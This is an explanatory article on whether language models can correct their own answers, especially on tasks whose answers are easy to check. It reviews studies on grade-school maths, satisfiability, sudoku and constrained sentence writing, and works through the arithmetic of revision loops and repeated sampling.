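# Self-correction of language models on tasks whose answers are easy to check

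## Self-correction and the tasks whose answers can be checked

Self-correction is a procedure in which a large language model produces an answer, receives or writes feedback on it, and then revises it, without retraining. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue any text a user supplies, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. People rereading their work catch many mistakes that they missed while writing. If models do too, a second pass is an easy way to get a better answer. Early studies reported gains in arithmetic, coding and dialogue. Later ones found that a second pass often left the score unchanged or lowered it, and that models had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

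Much of the disagreement stems from the choice of task. Here, a task is verifiable if people can easily judge an answer right or wrong from the task statement alone. A request for a sentence containing the words "dog", "frisbee" and "catch" is verifiable, because anyone can see whether a reply meets it. A question about the population of Lyon in 1850 is not, because checking the answer requires outside information. Some researchers suspect that self-correction works on verifiable tasks and few others.

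### The loop and its feedback

The basic self-correction loop has three stages. The model first reads the task and writes an initial response. It then receives feedback, which may be a verdict alone ("wrong") or a comment on what to change. Finally, it uses the task, its first answer and the feedback to write a revision. Many experimenters repeat the loop several times, and some leave out written feedback and just ask the model for a better version.

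In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. If the numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 11 and the model first answers 8 × (5 − 2), the feedback might read, "The value is 24, but you have not used the 11." A good revision would be (11 − 5) × 8 ÷ 2.

That feedback could come from the model itself, if it rereads its expression and detects that the 11 is missing. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if no tool, answer key or human helps. The feedback could also come from an outside tool, such as a ten-line script that evaluates the expression and compares its numbers with those in the puzzle. For other tasks, the tool may be a code interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker. Finally, the feedback could come from an answer key, a list of correct solutions that the experimenters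 hold. This is called oracle feedback, and it is limited to experiments because a user who already had the correct answer would have no reason to ask.

Researchers measure the gain from self-correction against the initial response. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes one way this comparison can mislead. In models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), most of the apparent gain came from format repair. The second pass put the same answer into a format that the grading script could read, and the script counted this as a correction.

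### What the 2024 survey found

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that experiments on self-correction disagreed so badly because researchers had been asking three different questions under one name. The first is whether a model can improve its best-possible initial response using only its own abilities. The second is whether it can do so with outside information. The third is whether the final answer is better than what other methods would produce.

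Much of the survey's argument depends on the "best-possible initial response", the best first answer the model can produce using whatever information the correcting stage can use. If an experimenter uses a careless prompt for the first attempt and a careful one for the second, the answer will improve, but a careful prompt at the start might have had the same effect. Kamoi and colleagues call such a set-up unfair. Their examples include work on harmful text in which only the correction prompt asks the model to avoid harm, and RARR, a method that lets the model search the web while correcting but not while drafting. They consider it fair to use a code interpreter only for correction, because there is no easy way to use one to write a better first draft.

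Set-ups also differ in whether they are realistic. An unrealistic set-up relies on information that nobody would have in actual use, above all the correct answer. RCI, a prompting method from 2023, used the answer key to decide when to stop correcting, so it never risked changing a right answer to a wrong one. A user without the key would face that risk. Kamoi and colleagues argue that experiments of this kind cannot settle any of the three questions.

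After these exclusions, little positive evidence for intrinsic self-correction remained. Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which a model improved its own best first answers on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. They did find that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback exists, and after fine-tuning (further training) on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing feedback. Models mostly cannot work out what is wrong with their answers, though they revise well enough when reliably told.

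Later experiments partly support this. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how models revise flawed responses with and without an outside comment. When the researchers had planted the flaws, a large model fixed 86.3% of them unaided and 95.6% with the comment. The comment helped a small model far more, raising its rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Even with reliable feedback, models do not always correct their errors. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a second model, which could see the correct answer, comment on the answering model's attempts, and gave the answering model up to ten tries. They also estimated the accuracy that an ideal model would reach on each task if it took in all the feedback. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, even the best of the models ended 15 to 25% below that ceiling. On GPQA, a set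 of graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8%. In most of the remaining errors, the comment was clear and accurate but the model failed to act on it.

Those comments came from a language model, and some of them may have been bad. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using tasks whose requirements a program can test exactly: a text of a prescribed length that keeps certain phrases, a text with particular words in particular positions, or a text that combines a sentence count with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had eight revisions to fix them. Averaged over the three kinds of task, success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better first drafts do not explain the spread. Starting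 from identical drafts on the length task, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases and GLM-4 9B, a model of similar size, in 12.9%. Failing models often resubmitted an earlier draft unchanged.

The claim about the bottleneck therefore depends on the model and the task. With correct feedback, revision is nearly solved for the strongest models of 2026 when the requirements are short and explicit. For smaller models, revision is a separate bottleneck that remains even with a perfect check. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) goes further and measures three abilities separately: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the error, and correcting it.

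The survey ends with a checklist for experimenters, which is also useful for judging claims in this field. Experimenters should state which of the three questions they are asking and which kind of set-up they use, keep the answer key out of the correction process, and report the scale of any fine-tuning. If they claim that a model improved on its own best answer, they need strong prompts for the first attempt. If they claim that self-correction beats other methods, they must compare it with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. These include self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over many answers, and generate-and-rank, which uses a scorer to pick the best of many. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the quality of the feedback directly, for instance by how often it detects an error, which few experimenters had done. A shorter list covers negative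 results. Experimenters who report that self-correction fails should have given it strong prompts too, and should say if they left out a tool that would be available in real life.

### The passage on verifiable tasks

The survey discusses verifiable tasks in six sentences of its part on outside tools and knowledge, although its point is that these tasks need no outside help. Kamoi and colleagues write that the nature of some tasks "allows the correctness of the responses to be verified easily, even without external information." They give two examples. The first is the constrained-generation task from the Self-Refine experiment, which they describe as writing a sentence that includes five specified words. You can check the result by looking for the five words. The second is the Game of 24 as it appears in Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through partial solutions. You can check the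 result by seeing whether it comes to 24. They think self-correction works well on such tasks because the tasks are "in the same situations as using strong external tools or the oracle information" for producing feedback.

This is an argument by analogy, and Kamoi and colleagues offer no measurement to support it. Of their two examples, only the sentence task involves self-correction. They note that the other, Tree of Thoughts, falls outside their definition because it generates and ranks candidates without revising a finished answer. They also don't say who does the checking. They write of the sentence task, "We can easily evaluate the correctness", and a human reader or a short script plainly can. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model can too, and whether it does so when prompted.

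The check they describe for the Game of 24 is also too weak. A checker that tests only the value would accept 8 × (5 − 2), which equals 24 but leaves out the 11. One more line of code would fix this, but the mistake shows how easily people call a task verifiable when they have considered only half of its requirements.

### Which tasks qualify

A stricter definition helps here. Let $x$ be the task statement and $y$ an answer. A check is a function $V(x, y)$ that returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and that has no other input: no answer key, no encyclopaedia, no opinion poll. Many tasks list several requirements $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each of which an answer either meets (1) or fails (0). The check is then their product,

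$$V(x, y) = c_1(y) \cdot c_2(y) \cdots c_k(y),$$

so that one failure is enough for a rejection. Jiang, Liu and colleagues define success in just this way.

Three properties determine how useful such a function is. The first is completeness. A check is complete if it covers everything the task requires and nothing more, so that it accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one. A program with this property is a sound checker. A check that omits a requirement will accept wrong answers (false acceptance), and one that adds a requirement will reject correct ones (false rejection). The second property is speed, since a check that takes as long as solving the task is of little help. The third is how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. If the two are equally hard, a model that could check its answer reliably would usually have got it right the first time.

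| Task | What a check can do with prompt and answer | Complete? | Cheap? | Is finding much harder than checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with required words | Look for each word | For the words, yes; for sense and grammar, no | Yes | Little for three words, more for thirty |
| Game of 24 | Evaluate the expression and compare the numbers | Yes, if it does both | Yes | For a model, yes; a program can try every expression |
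| Satisfiability | Substitute the values into each clause | Yes for a proposed solution; no for "there is none" | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Sudoku | Inspect rows, columns, boxes and printed digits | Yes | Yes | Yes for a model, and for programs on very large grids |
| Graph colouring | Compare the two ends of every line | Yes for a fixed number of colours; no for "as few as possible" | Yes | Yes |
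| Code with tests in the prompt | Run the tests | No, other inputs remain | Usually | Often |
| Code without tests | See whether it runs | No | Yes, for that much | No full check to compare |
| List of separate facts | Split the list into single questions | No, the facts lie outside the prompt | Each question is short | Somewhat, for a model |
| Word problem with a numeric answer | Solve it again, or substitute the number back | Sometimes | About as costly as solving | Usually not |
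| Factual question | See whether the reply has the right form | No | Yes, for that much | Little; both need the same knowledge |
| Essay | Count words, look for required parts | No | Yes, for that much | No agreed check to compare |

In the Game of 24, how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one depends on the solver. Four numbers in any order, three operations chosen from four, and five ways of placing the brackets give at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, which a computer can test in an instant. A model that writes its expression from left to right has no such list to go through, and must choose its first operation before it has worked out the rest.

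Satisfiability is the clearest example in the table of a task whose answers are easy to check. The task is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that a logical formula comes out true. In the 3-SAT variant, the formula is a series of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms, and every clause must be true. Checking an assignment takes one reading of the formula, but finding one by brute force with 50 variables may take $2^{50}$ attempts, about a quadrillion. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats satisfiability as the extreme case of verifiability in experiments that link verifiability to larger gains from intrinsic self-correction.

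Until recently, most computer scientists believed that finding a solution takes exponential time in the worst case, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. OpenAI published its own refutation in the same month. However, the practical gap between finding a solution and checking one has hardly changed. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries all the possibilities unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

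Sudoku and graph colouring, in which one colours the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour, resemble satisfiability, but a simple check can miss something in each. A sudoku checker must confirm that the answer keeps the printed digits, or a model can submit a valid grid that solves a different puzzle. In graph colouring, if the prompt allows a set number of colours, such as four, the check is complete. If it asks for as few colours as possible, checking each line confirms that the colouring is valid, but not that it uses the fewest colours. A formula with no solution raises the same difficulty, because "There is none" may be the correct reply, but nobody can confirm it by substituting values.

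In some tasks, though, checking an answer is harder than finding one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of two networks that must differ in structure. It is easy to draw such a pair, perhaps by adding a line to one network, but much harder to decide whether an arbitrary pair differs. In general, finding an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because only one is needed, while a checker must still decide the borderline cases.

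Code is an intermediate case. When the prompt contains tests, running them is a real check in the sense defined above, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought of, so a faulty program can still pass. When the prompt contains no tests, a model can write its own, but these can also fail correct programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that test suites written by models reject correct programs that solve the problem in unanticipated ways. Listing everything that would count as acceptable is itself a generation task, so the model can leave things out. Hidden tests that only the experimenters can see are equivalent to an answer key.

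### Lists that split into separate facts

The survey's clearest exception is for another kind of task, one whose answer can be split into parts that a model can check one at a time. Its example is Chain-of-Verification, a method for reducing invented facts that Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The same model carries out all four steps without tools. It drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and uses the results to write a final answer. In the better versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it cannot simply copy its own mistakes.

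When ChatGPT was asked for politicians born in New York, its list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, it answered Chicago, Queens and Boston, and its final list kept Trump and dropped the other two. The model already contained the correct birthplaces but had not used them when generating the long list. In an experiment with Llama 65B and 56 questions of this type, only about 17% of the names in the first lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

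In that experiment, the share of correct names rose from 0.17 to 0.36. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The procedure removed roughly three quarters of the errors and a third of the correct names, so a good part of the gain came from listing fewer names. The results for short biographies look better in this respect. The factual score, which a separate program computed using retrieved documents, rose from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

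Under the strict definition, these list questions are not verifiable. Hillary Clinton's birthplace does not follow from the wording of the prompt, so a program that had only the prompt and the list could not check the answer. The method works because a model answers a short question about one person more accurately than it compiles a long list. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by what the model knows. They also found that open questions such as "Where was she born?" worked better than yes-or-no questions such as "Was she born in New York?", because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests. Kamoi and colleagues count decomposable answers among the few cases where checking is clearly easier than generating, but they warn that many real tasks do not decompose this way.

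### Three meanings of "checkable"

Answers to school word problems are easy for researchers to check, but generally not for users. If a problem asks how many apples are left, the answer is a single number, and researchers have that number in a file, so they can grade many answers quickly. But the number is not in the prompt. A program with only the prompt and the reply "14" would have to solve the problem itself to know whether 14 is right, unless the problem allows the number to be put back into it. Much of the early confusion about self-correction came from overlooking this difference.

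By contrast, a task that asks for a sentence containing certain words can't have a complete answer key because too many sentences are acceptable, but a program can quickly check any given sentence for the words. Satisfiability formulas with many solutions are also hard to write a full key for and easy to check. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore graded sudoku and 3-SAT answers by the rules of the puzzle, since these problems may have several solutions, and graded the other tasks by comparison with a stored answer.

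Intrinsic self-correction depends on whether the model itself can check the answer reliably, which neither the key nor the program establishes. Lu and colleagues tested this ability by having 37 models judge answers to nine sets of tasks as correct or incorrect. Answers to Sudoku and 3-SAT problems were comparatively easy to judge, as one would expect. So were answers in school and competition mathematics, even though there is generally no quick way to check them from the prompt alone. Answers to questions that require specialist or everyday knowledge were harder to judge. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because judging such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

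They also found that models tended to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by a closely related model from the same family. This can sharply reduce the benefit of checking. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of nine percentage points. If it accepted only 10% of the wrong ones, 93% of the accepted answers would be right. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the accuracy of the accepted answers and the accuracy of all answers the verifier gain. When models judged themselves, it was small on every task, including sudoku.

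Stronger models also have this problem. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), how easily a model detects errors depends on the ability of the model that made them, and how well it recognises correct answers depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. A model may therefore recognise an answer that it would not have given. But when the researchers retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer while still confirming both the new and the old, which makes their judgement little help in revising an answer. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap between recognising and producing answers from computational gaps, as in sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, in which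 a model prefers better writing than it can produce and no objective measure settles whether it is right.

### How far an easy check is like an answer key

On a verifiable task, a sound checker is as trustworthy as an answer key because it never passes a wrong answer or fails a right one. Kamoi and colleagues are therefore right, in their survey, to treat the two as comparable in the quality of their signal. This is true of a checking program, but it is true of the model's own check only to the extent that the model carries it out without error.

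An answer key is available only if someone has already solved the problem, while a check requires only that the problem has been stated. By the survey's own standards, feedback from a key makes an experiment unrealistic, but any user who can run a script can get feedback from a check. Users can therefore obtain the gains on verifiable tasks in practice, unlike those in the oracle results.

The key also contains the answer itself, which can leak into feedback that draws on the key. In the *Feedback Friction* experiment, Jiang and colleagues had to mask the final answer wherever it appeared in a comment. Even a bare "wrong" reveals something when there are few options, since three rejections on a four-choice question leave only the correct one. A check computed from the prompt has no solution to leak. It can show that the 11 is missing, but the model still has to find a place for it.

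Because answers are so easy to check, a user can also ask the same question twenty times and keep any answer that passes, without feedback or revision. This method is known as repeated sampling. The survey's call for comparison with strong baselines using equal compute therefore matters most on verifiable tasks. If a model goes from 40% to 70% after three rounds of checked revision, we still need to know how much of that gain it would have achieved by making three fresh attempts and using the same checker to select among them.

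## Grade-school maths with and without the answer key

School word problems are a good place to measure how much perfect feedback helps, because researchers have the answer key and users don't. Researchers can run the same correction loop with the key and without it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

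The researchers chose three sets of questions on which others had reported clear gains from self-correction. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems, such as what a month of yoghurt costs at two pots a day. CommonSenseQA has 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer 100 of them from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question, but to save money the researchers gave GPT-4 only 200 from each of the first two sets.

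### One loop with two stopping rules

The model answered a question, was told to review its answer and find problems with it, and then answered again in light of those problems. It had at most two rounds of review. In the oracle version, the loop ended as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model got another turn only if it was wrong, though it never saw the correct answer. In the intrinsic version, nothing stopped the loop early, so the model reviewed both right and wrong answers.

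| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds with the key | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

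Accuracy rose in all six cases with the key and fell in all six without it. Some differences were only a few questions. GPT-4 solved 191 of its 200 GSM8K problems at the first attempt, 195 with the key and 178 without it. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 answered one fewer question correctly without the key than at its first attempt.

Two of GPT-3.5's answers illustrate the problem. The first was to a question about a host who needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 initially subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18, then found the mistake and gave the correct $24. In the second, it correctly worked out that 60 pots of yoghurt cost $75. When told to find problems with this answer, it invented one and changed the total to $37.50.

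The collapse on CommonSenseQA probably has the same cause. Huang and colleagues point out that its wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt that casts doubt on the model's first choice may push it to another. They tried other review prompts on GSM8K and found no improvement. They also argue that searching for a prompt that raises the score would no longer test intrinsic self-correction, because the search would use feedback from people or from solved examples.

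### The arithmetic of a loop

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before a round of correction. Let $r$ be the share of those right answers that the round spoils, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1 - r) + (1 - a)f.$$

With a perfect check, whether an answer key or a sound checker, $r$ is zero because the model never revises a right answer. Accuracy then cannot fall, however poorly the model revises.

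Without a perfect check, a round helps only if $(1-a)f$ is greater than $ar$, or equivalently if

$$\frac{f}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

To improve its accuracy on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had to fix wrong answers at more than about three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. For GPT-4, the required ratio was about 21. The better a model is at a task, the more discriminating its review has to be, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

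On CommonSenseQA, one round of self-correction without the answer key lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The model must have changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also fixed some wrong answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens when the loop repeats. If $r$ and $f$ stay the same from round to round, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

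$$a_t = U - (1 - r - f)^t (U - a_0), \qquad U = \frac{f}{r + f},$$

where $a_0$ is the initial accuracy. Accuracy settles at $U$, which does not depend on the starting point. A model that spoils 10% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones will end up near 67%, whether it started at 50% or at 80%. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round, predicted the next few, and found a close match on eight models and eight datasets, including GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. Applied to GPT-3.5's two intrinsic rounds on CommonSenseQA, the formula implies that the model spoiled about 64% of its right answers and fixed about 45% of its wrong ones in each round. The limit is then 41%, roughly where it finished.

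With a perfect check, the formula becomes $1 - (1 - f)^t(1 - a_0)$, which approaches 100%. This is almost the formula for repeated sampling. Suppose a model makes $k$ independent tries at a question, each with probability $p$ of being right, and a sound checker keeps any right answer. The model fails only if all $k$ tries are wrong, so its chance of success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

The two formulas agree if a revision is right exactly as often as a fresh try. Accuracy can therefore rise a lot over the rounds of a checked loop even if the model learns nothing from its feedback. At $p = 0.4$, three tries with a sound checker give 78.4% accuracy.

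That figure assumes that every question is equally hard. If a model has an 80% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the others, its average is still 40%, but three tries raise that to only 49.6%. So real gains from retrying tend to level off sooner than the formula predicts from average accuracy.

### Guessing with the key

CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so one can calculate how much accuracy improves from using the key without any reasoning. Huang and colleagues replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet marked wrong. GPT-3.5 starts with 75.8% right and 24.2% wrong. After the first rejection, four options remain, so a random guess fixes a quarter of the errors, or 6.05 percentage points. A second guess, among three options, fixes a third of the remaining errors, or another 6.05 points. This brings accuracy to 87.9%, compared with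 the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers. Random guessing therefore reproduces 12.1 of the 13.9 points gained.

Random guessing would correct more of GPT-4's errors than its own revisions did. Two guesses would raise its accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, while its revisions raised it to 85.5%. On the 200 questions, GPT-4 fixed 7 of its 36 errors, and random guessing would fix 18 on average. The comparison slightly favours the guesser because it never returns to a rejected option, as a model may, and so reaches 100% after four guesses.

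GSM8K questions aren't multiple choice, so a lucky guess is unlikely. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its errors in two rounds, and some of this may be real correction. But two fresh attempts would also fix about 35% if each succeeded on 19% of the problems that the model first got wrong.

Huang and colleagues found that multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, did no better than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers.

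### Self-Refine on the same problems

A few months earlier, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had tested up to four rounds of intrinsic self-correction on seven tasks and reported large gains on all but maths. On GSM8K, an older GPT-3.5 model stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Gains on the other tasks ranged from 3.6 to 49.2 points, though Huang and colleagues later disputed the gain on writing sentences with required words.

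Madaan and colleagues attribute the poor result in maths to the feedback. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good", although a quarter of its answers were wrong. Both $r$ and $f$ were therefore close to zero, and the loop had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues' prompt told the model to find problems, which made it change many more answers. The wording of the prompt therefore affects how often a model revises, but neither prompt got the model to revise mainly its wrong answers.

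Madaan and colleagues also ran a version in which the answer key decided whether the model should rewrite. They report a gain of more than 5 points in the main text, but their detailed results show smaller gains of 4.8 points for the older GPT-3.5 model, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.9 for GPT-4. The models fixed only 6 to 13% of their errors, compared with 35% in the other experiment. One likely reason is that the key only triggered the rewrite, while the model still wrote the comment that guided it. If the model usually found nothing wrong, its comment offered little guidance for the rewrite.

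### The same error in someone else's words

A model that approves a wrong answer may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to recognise it but fail to when the error is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by using two versions of each test that differ only in where the same error appears. The wrong statement, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3, is either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

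Tsui tested 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning. On GSM8K problems with a planted mistake, they reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own reply. For trivial questions such as the sum above, the figures were 91.0% and 49.9%. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as one minus the ratio of accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply to accuracy when it is in the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across the models and datasets.

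The models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of these errors. Tsui blames their training examples, which are mostly polished answers. In the ordinary datasets, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced it by 76.0%.

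However, planted errors are not typical, because the model might never have made them itself. Tsui also took errors that small models had actually made and presented them as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many errors a model could have caught, but it suggests that models fail to correct most natural errors even when these are attributed to the user. Tsui's test measures whether models correct themselves without being asked to review anything, whereas GPT-3.5 was told to look for problems and also reported them in right answers.

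### Newer models

Reasoning models show little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, but they rarely change an answer once they have reached one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 solutions to competition-style maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They found the first complete answer in each solution and tracked what came after it. More than 90% of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This checking made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

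The two results are compatible. Kang and colleagues count self-correction only after the first complete answer, so an error the model corrects partway through its working is part of the first try. Training on solutions that recheck their answers also seems to help mainly by improving the first try. When they trained two ordinary models on solutions with either one or six candidate answers, accuracy was 4.05 points higher with six, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

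Without an answer key, models still often spoil more answers than they fix. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on maths, science and everyday reasoning. In its method, the model writes one step at a time. If an answer is wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step and continues from the point just before it. When the answer key was used to identify wrong answers, accuracy rose 20 to 40% above an ordinary single attempt, although part of the rise came from writing the first draft in steps.

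When the models judged their own answers, the loop spoiled 10.9% of the right ones and fixed 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the loop raises a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 36%. Samanta and colleagues tried asking for nine verdicts and revising only if all nine were negative. This spoiled fewer right answers (6.0%) but also fixed fewer wrong ones (3.5%), which leaves the break-even point at about 37%. Changing how strict the vote was changed how often the models revised, but didn't make them much better at choosing which answers to revise.

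The loop worked better with a simple safeguard, which restored the first answer unless the model had ended by accepting its current one. Loops that ran out of rounds had turned 77.4% of initially right answers into wrong ones, so discarding their results prevented much of the damage and produced a small net gain. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated correction did not consistently improve either multiple-choice or free answers, since a model may fix one mistake in an early round and make another later.

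The break-even point also explains how self-correction can help on very hard questions. A model that gets most of them wrong has few right answers that it could change to wrong ones, which may be one reason Stav and colleagues found some gains without an answer key on expert-level exam questions.

### Why weaker models sometimes correct more

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate of three models fixed the smallest share of its errors. The models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and were then asked to check their work. DeepSeek-Chat got 94.0% right and fixed 16.7% of its errors, GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and fixed 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70.4% right and fixed 29.1%.

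The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Repeating a calculation often fixes an arithmetic slip, but a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it again. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were arithmetic slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Selection would have a similar effect, because the problems a strong model gets wrong are mostly the hardest in the set.

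The evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed 5 of them, so its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35%, which covers nearly all of the plausible range for the other two models. The models also labelled their own errors, and may do this poorly. Claude recognised only 10.1% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed 29.1% of them, presumably by solving the problems again.

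The formula for repeated tries gives some support to the idea that stronger models' errors are harder to correct. If every round had the same independent chance of success as the first, three rounds would fix 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude's and 42% of DeepSeek's. The three rounds actually fixed 67.9%, 60.8% and 20.0%, respectively. The two weaker models did about as well as the formula predicts, while DeepSeek mostly kept failing on the same problems.

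Even if the paradox holds, weaker models may not gain more from self-correction in practice. The experiment sent only wrong answers back for revision, so it measured $f$ but not $r$. At these rates, GPT-3.5 could spoil up to 13.6% of its right answers in a round before losing accuracy overall, compared with only about 1.1% for DeepSeek.

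## Writing a sentence that contains thirty given words

Kamoi and colleagues cite writing sentences with required words as a task where self-correction works, relying on the gains that Madaan and colleagues reported for Self-Refine. But Huang and colleagues had already rerun the experiment a few months after that report, and they attributed much of the gain to the first prompt, which hadn't told the models to use all the words.

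### One model, three prompts

Self-Refine uses the same model to write, criticise and revise, with a separate prompt for each job. For a task $x$, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the generation prompt and the task, and writes a first answer, $y_0$.
2. The model reads the feedback prompt, the task and its latest answer, $y_t$, and writes a comment, $fb_t$.
3. If the comment signals that the answer is good enough, or the loop has reached its limit, the procedure ends and returns $y_t$.
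4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, $y_{t+1}$, and the loop goes back to step 2.

When it revises, the model sees every earlier answer and comment, which Madaan and colleagues included so that it could learn from past mistakes. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\|$ joins two texts end to end, a revision is

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t).$$

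The prompts consist largely of worked examples. The examples in the feedback prompts show comments that point to a specific fault and suggest a fix. The loop normally returns the last answer, even if an earlier one was better.

### The task and its feedback

CommonGen, an older test, gives a model three to five related words, such as "boat", "building", "harbour", "moor" and "quay", and asks for a sentence that uses them. The test soon became too easy. According to *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024), GPT-3.5 included every word in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 95%. Madaan and colleagues made a harder version, CommonGen-Hard, with 20 to 30 words per list, and tested the models on 200 lists. One list has "vest", "dunk", "plaster", "cupcake", "priest" and 25 others. The score is coverage, the share of the listed words that appear in the answer.

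A word counts in any of its forms, so in one of the worked examples "caught" satisfies the requirement for "catch". A program that searched for the exact letters would wrongly report "catch" as missing, and it would also find "rest" inside "forest". A correct checking program has to split the text into words and reduce each to its dictionary form, which is still easy.

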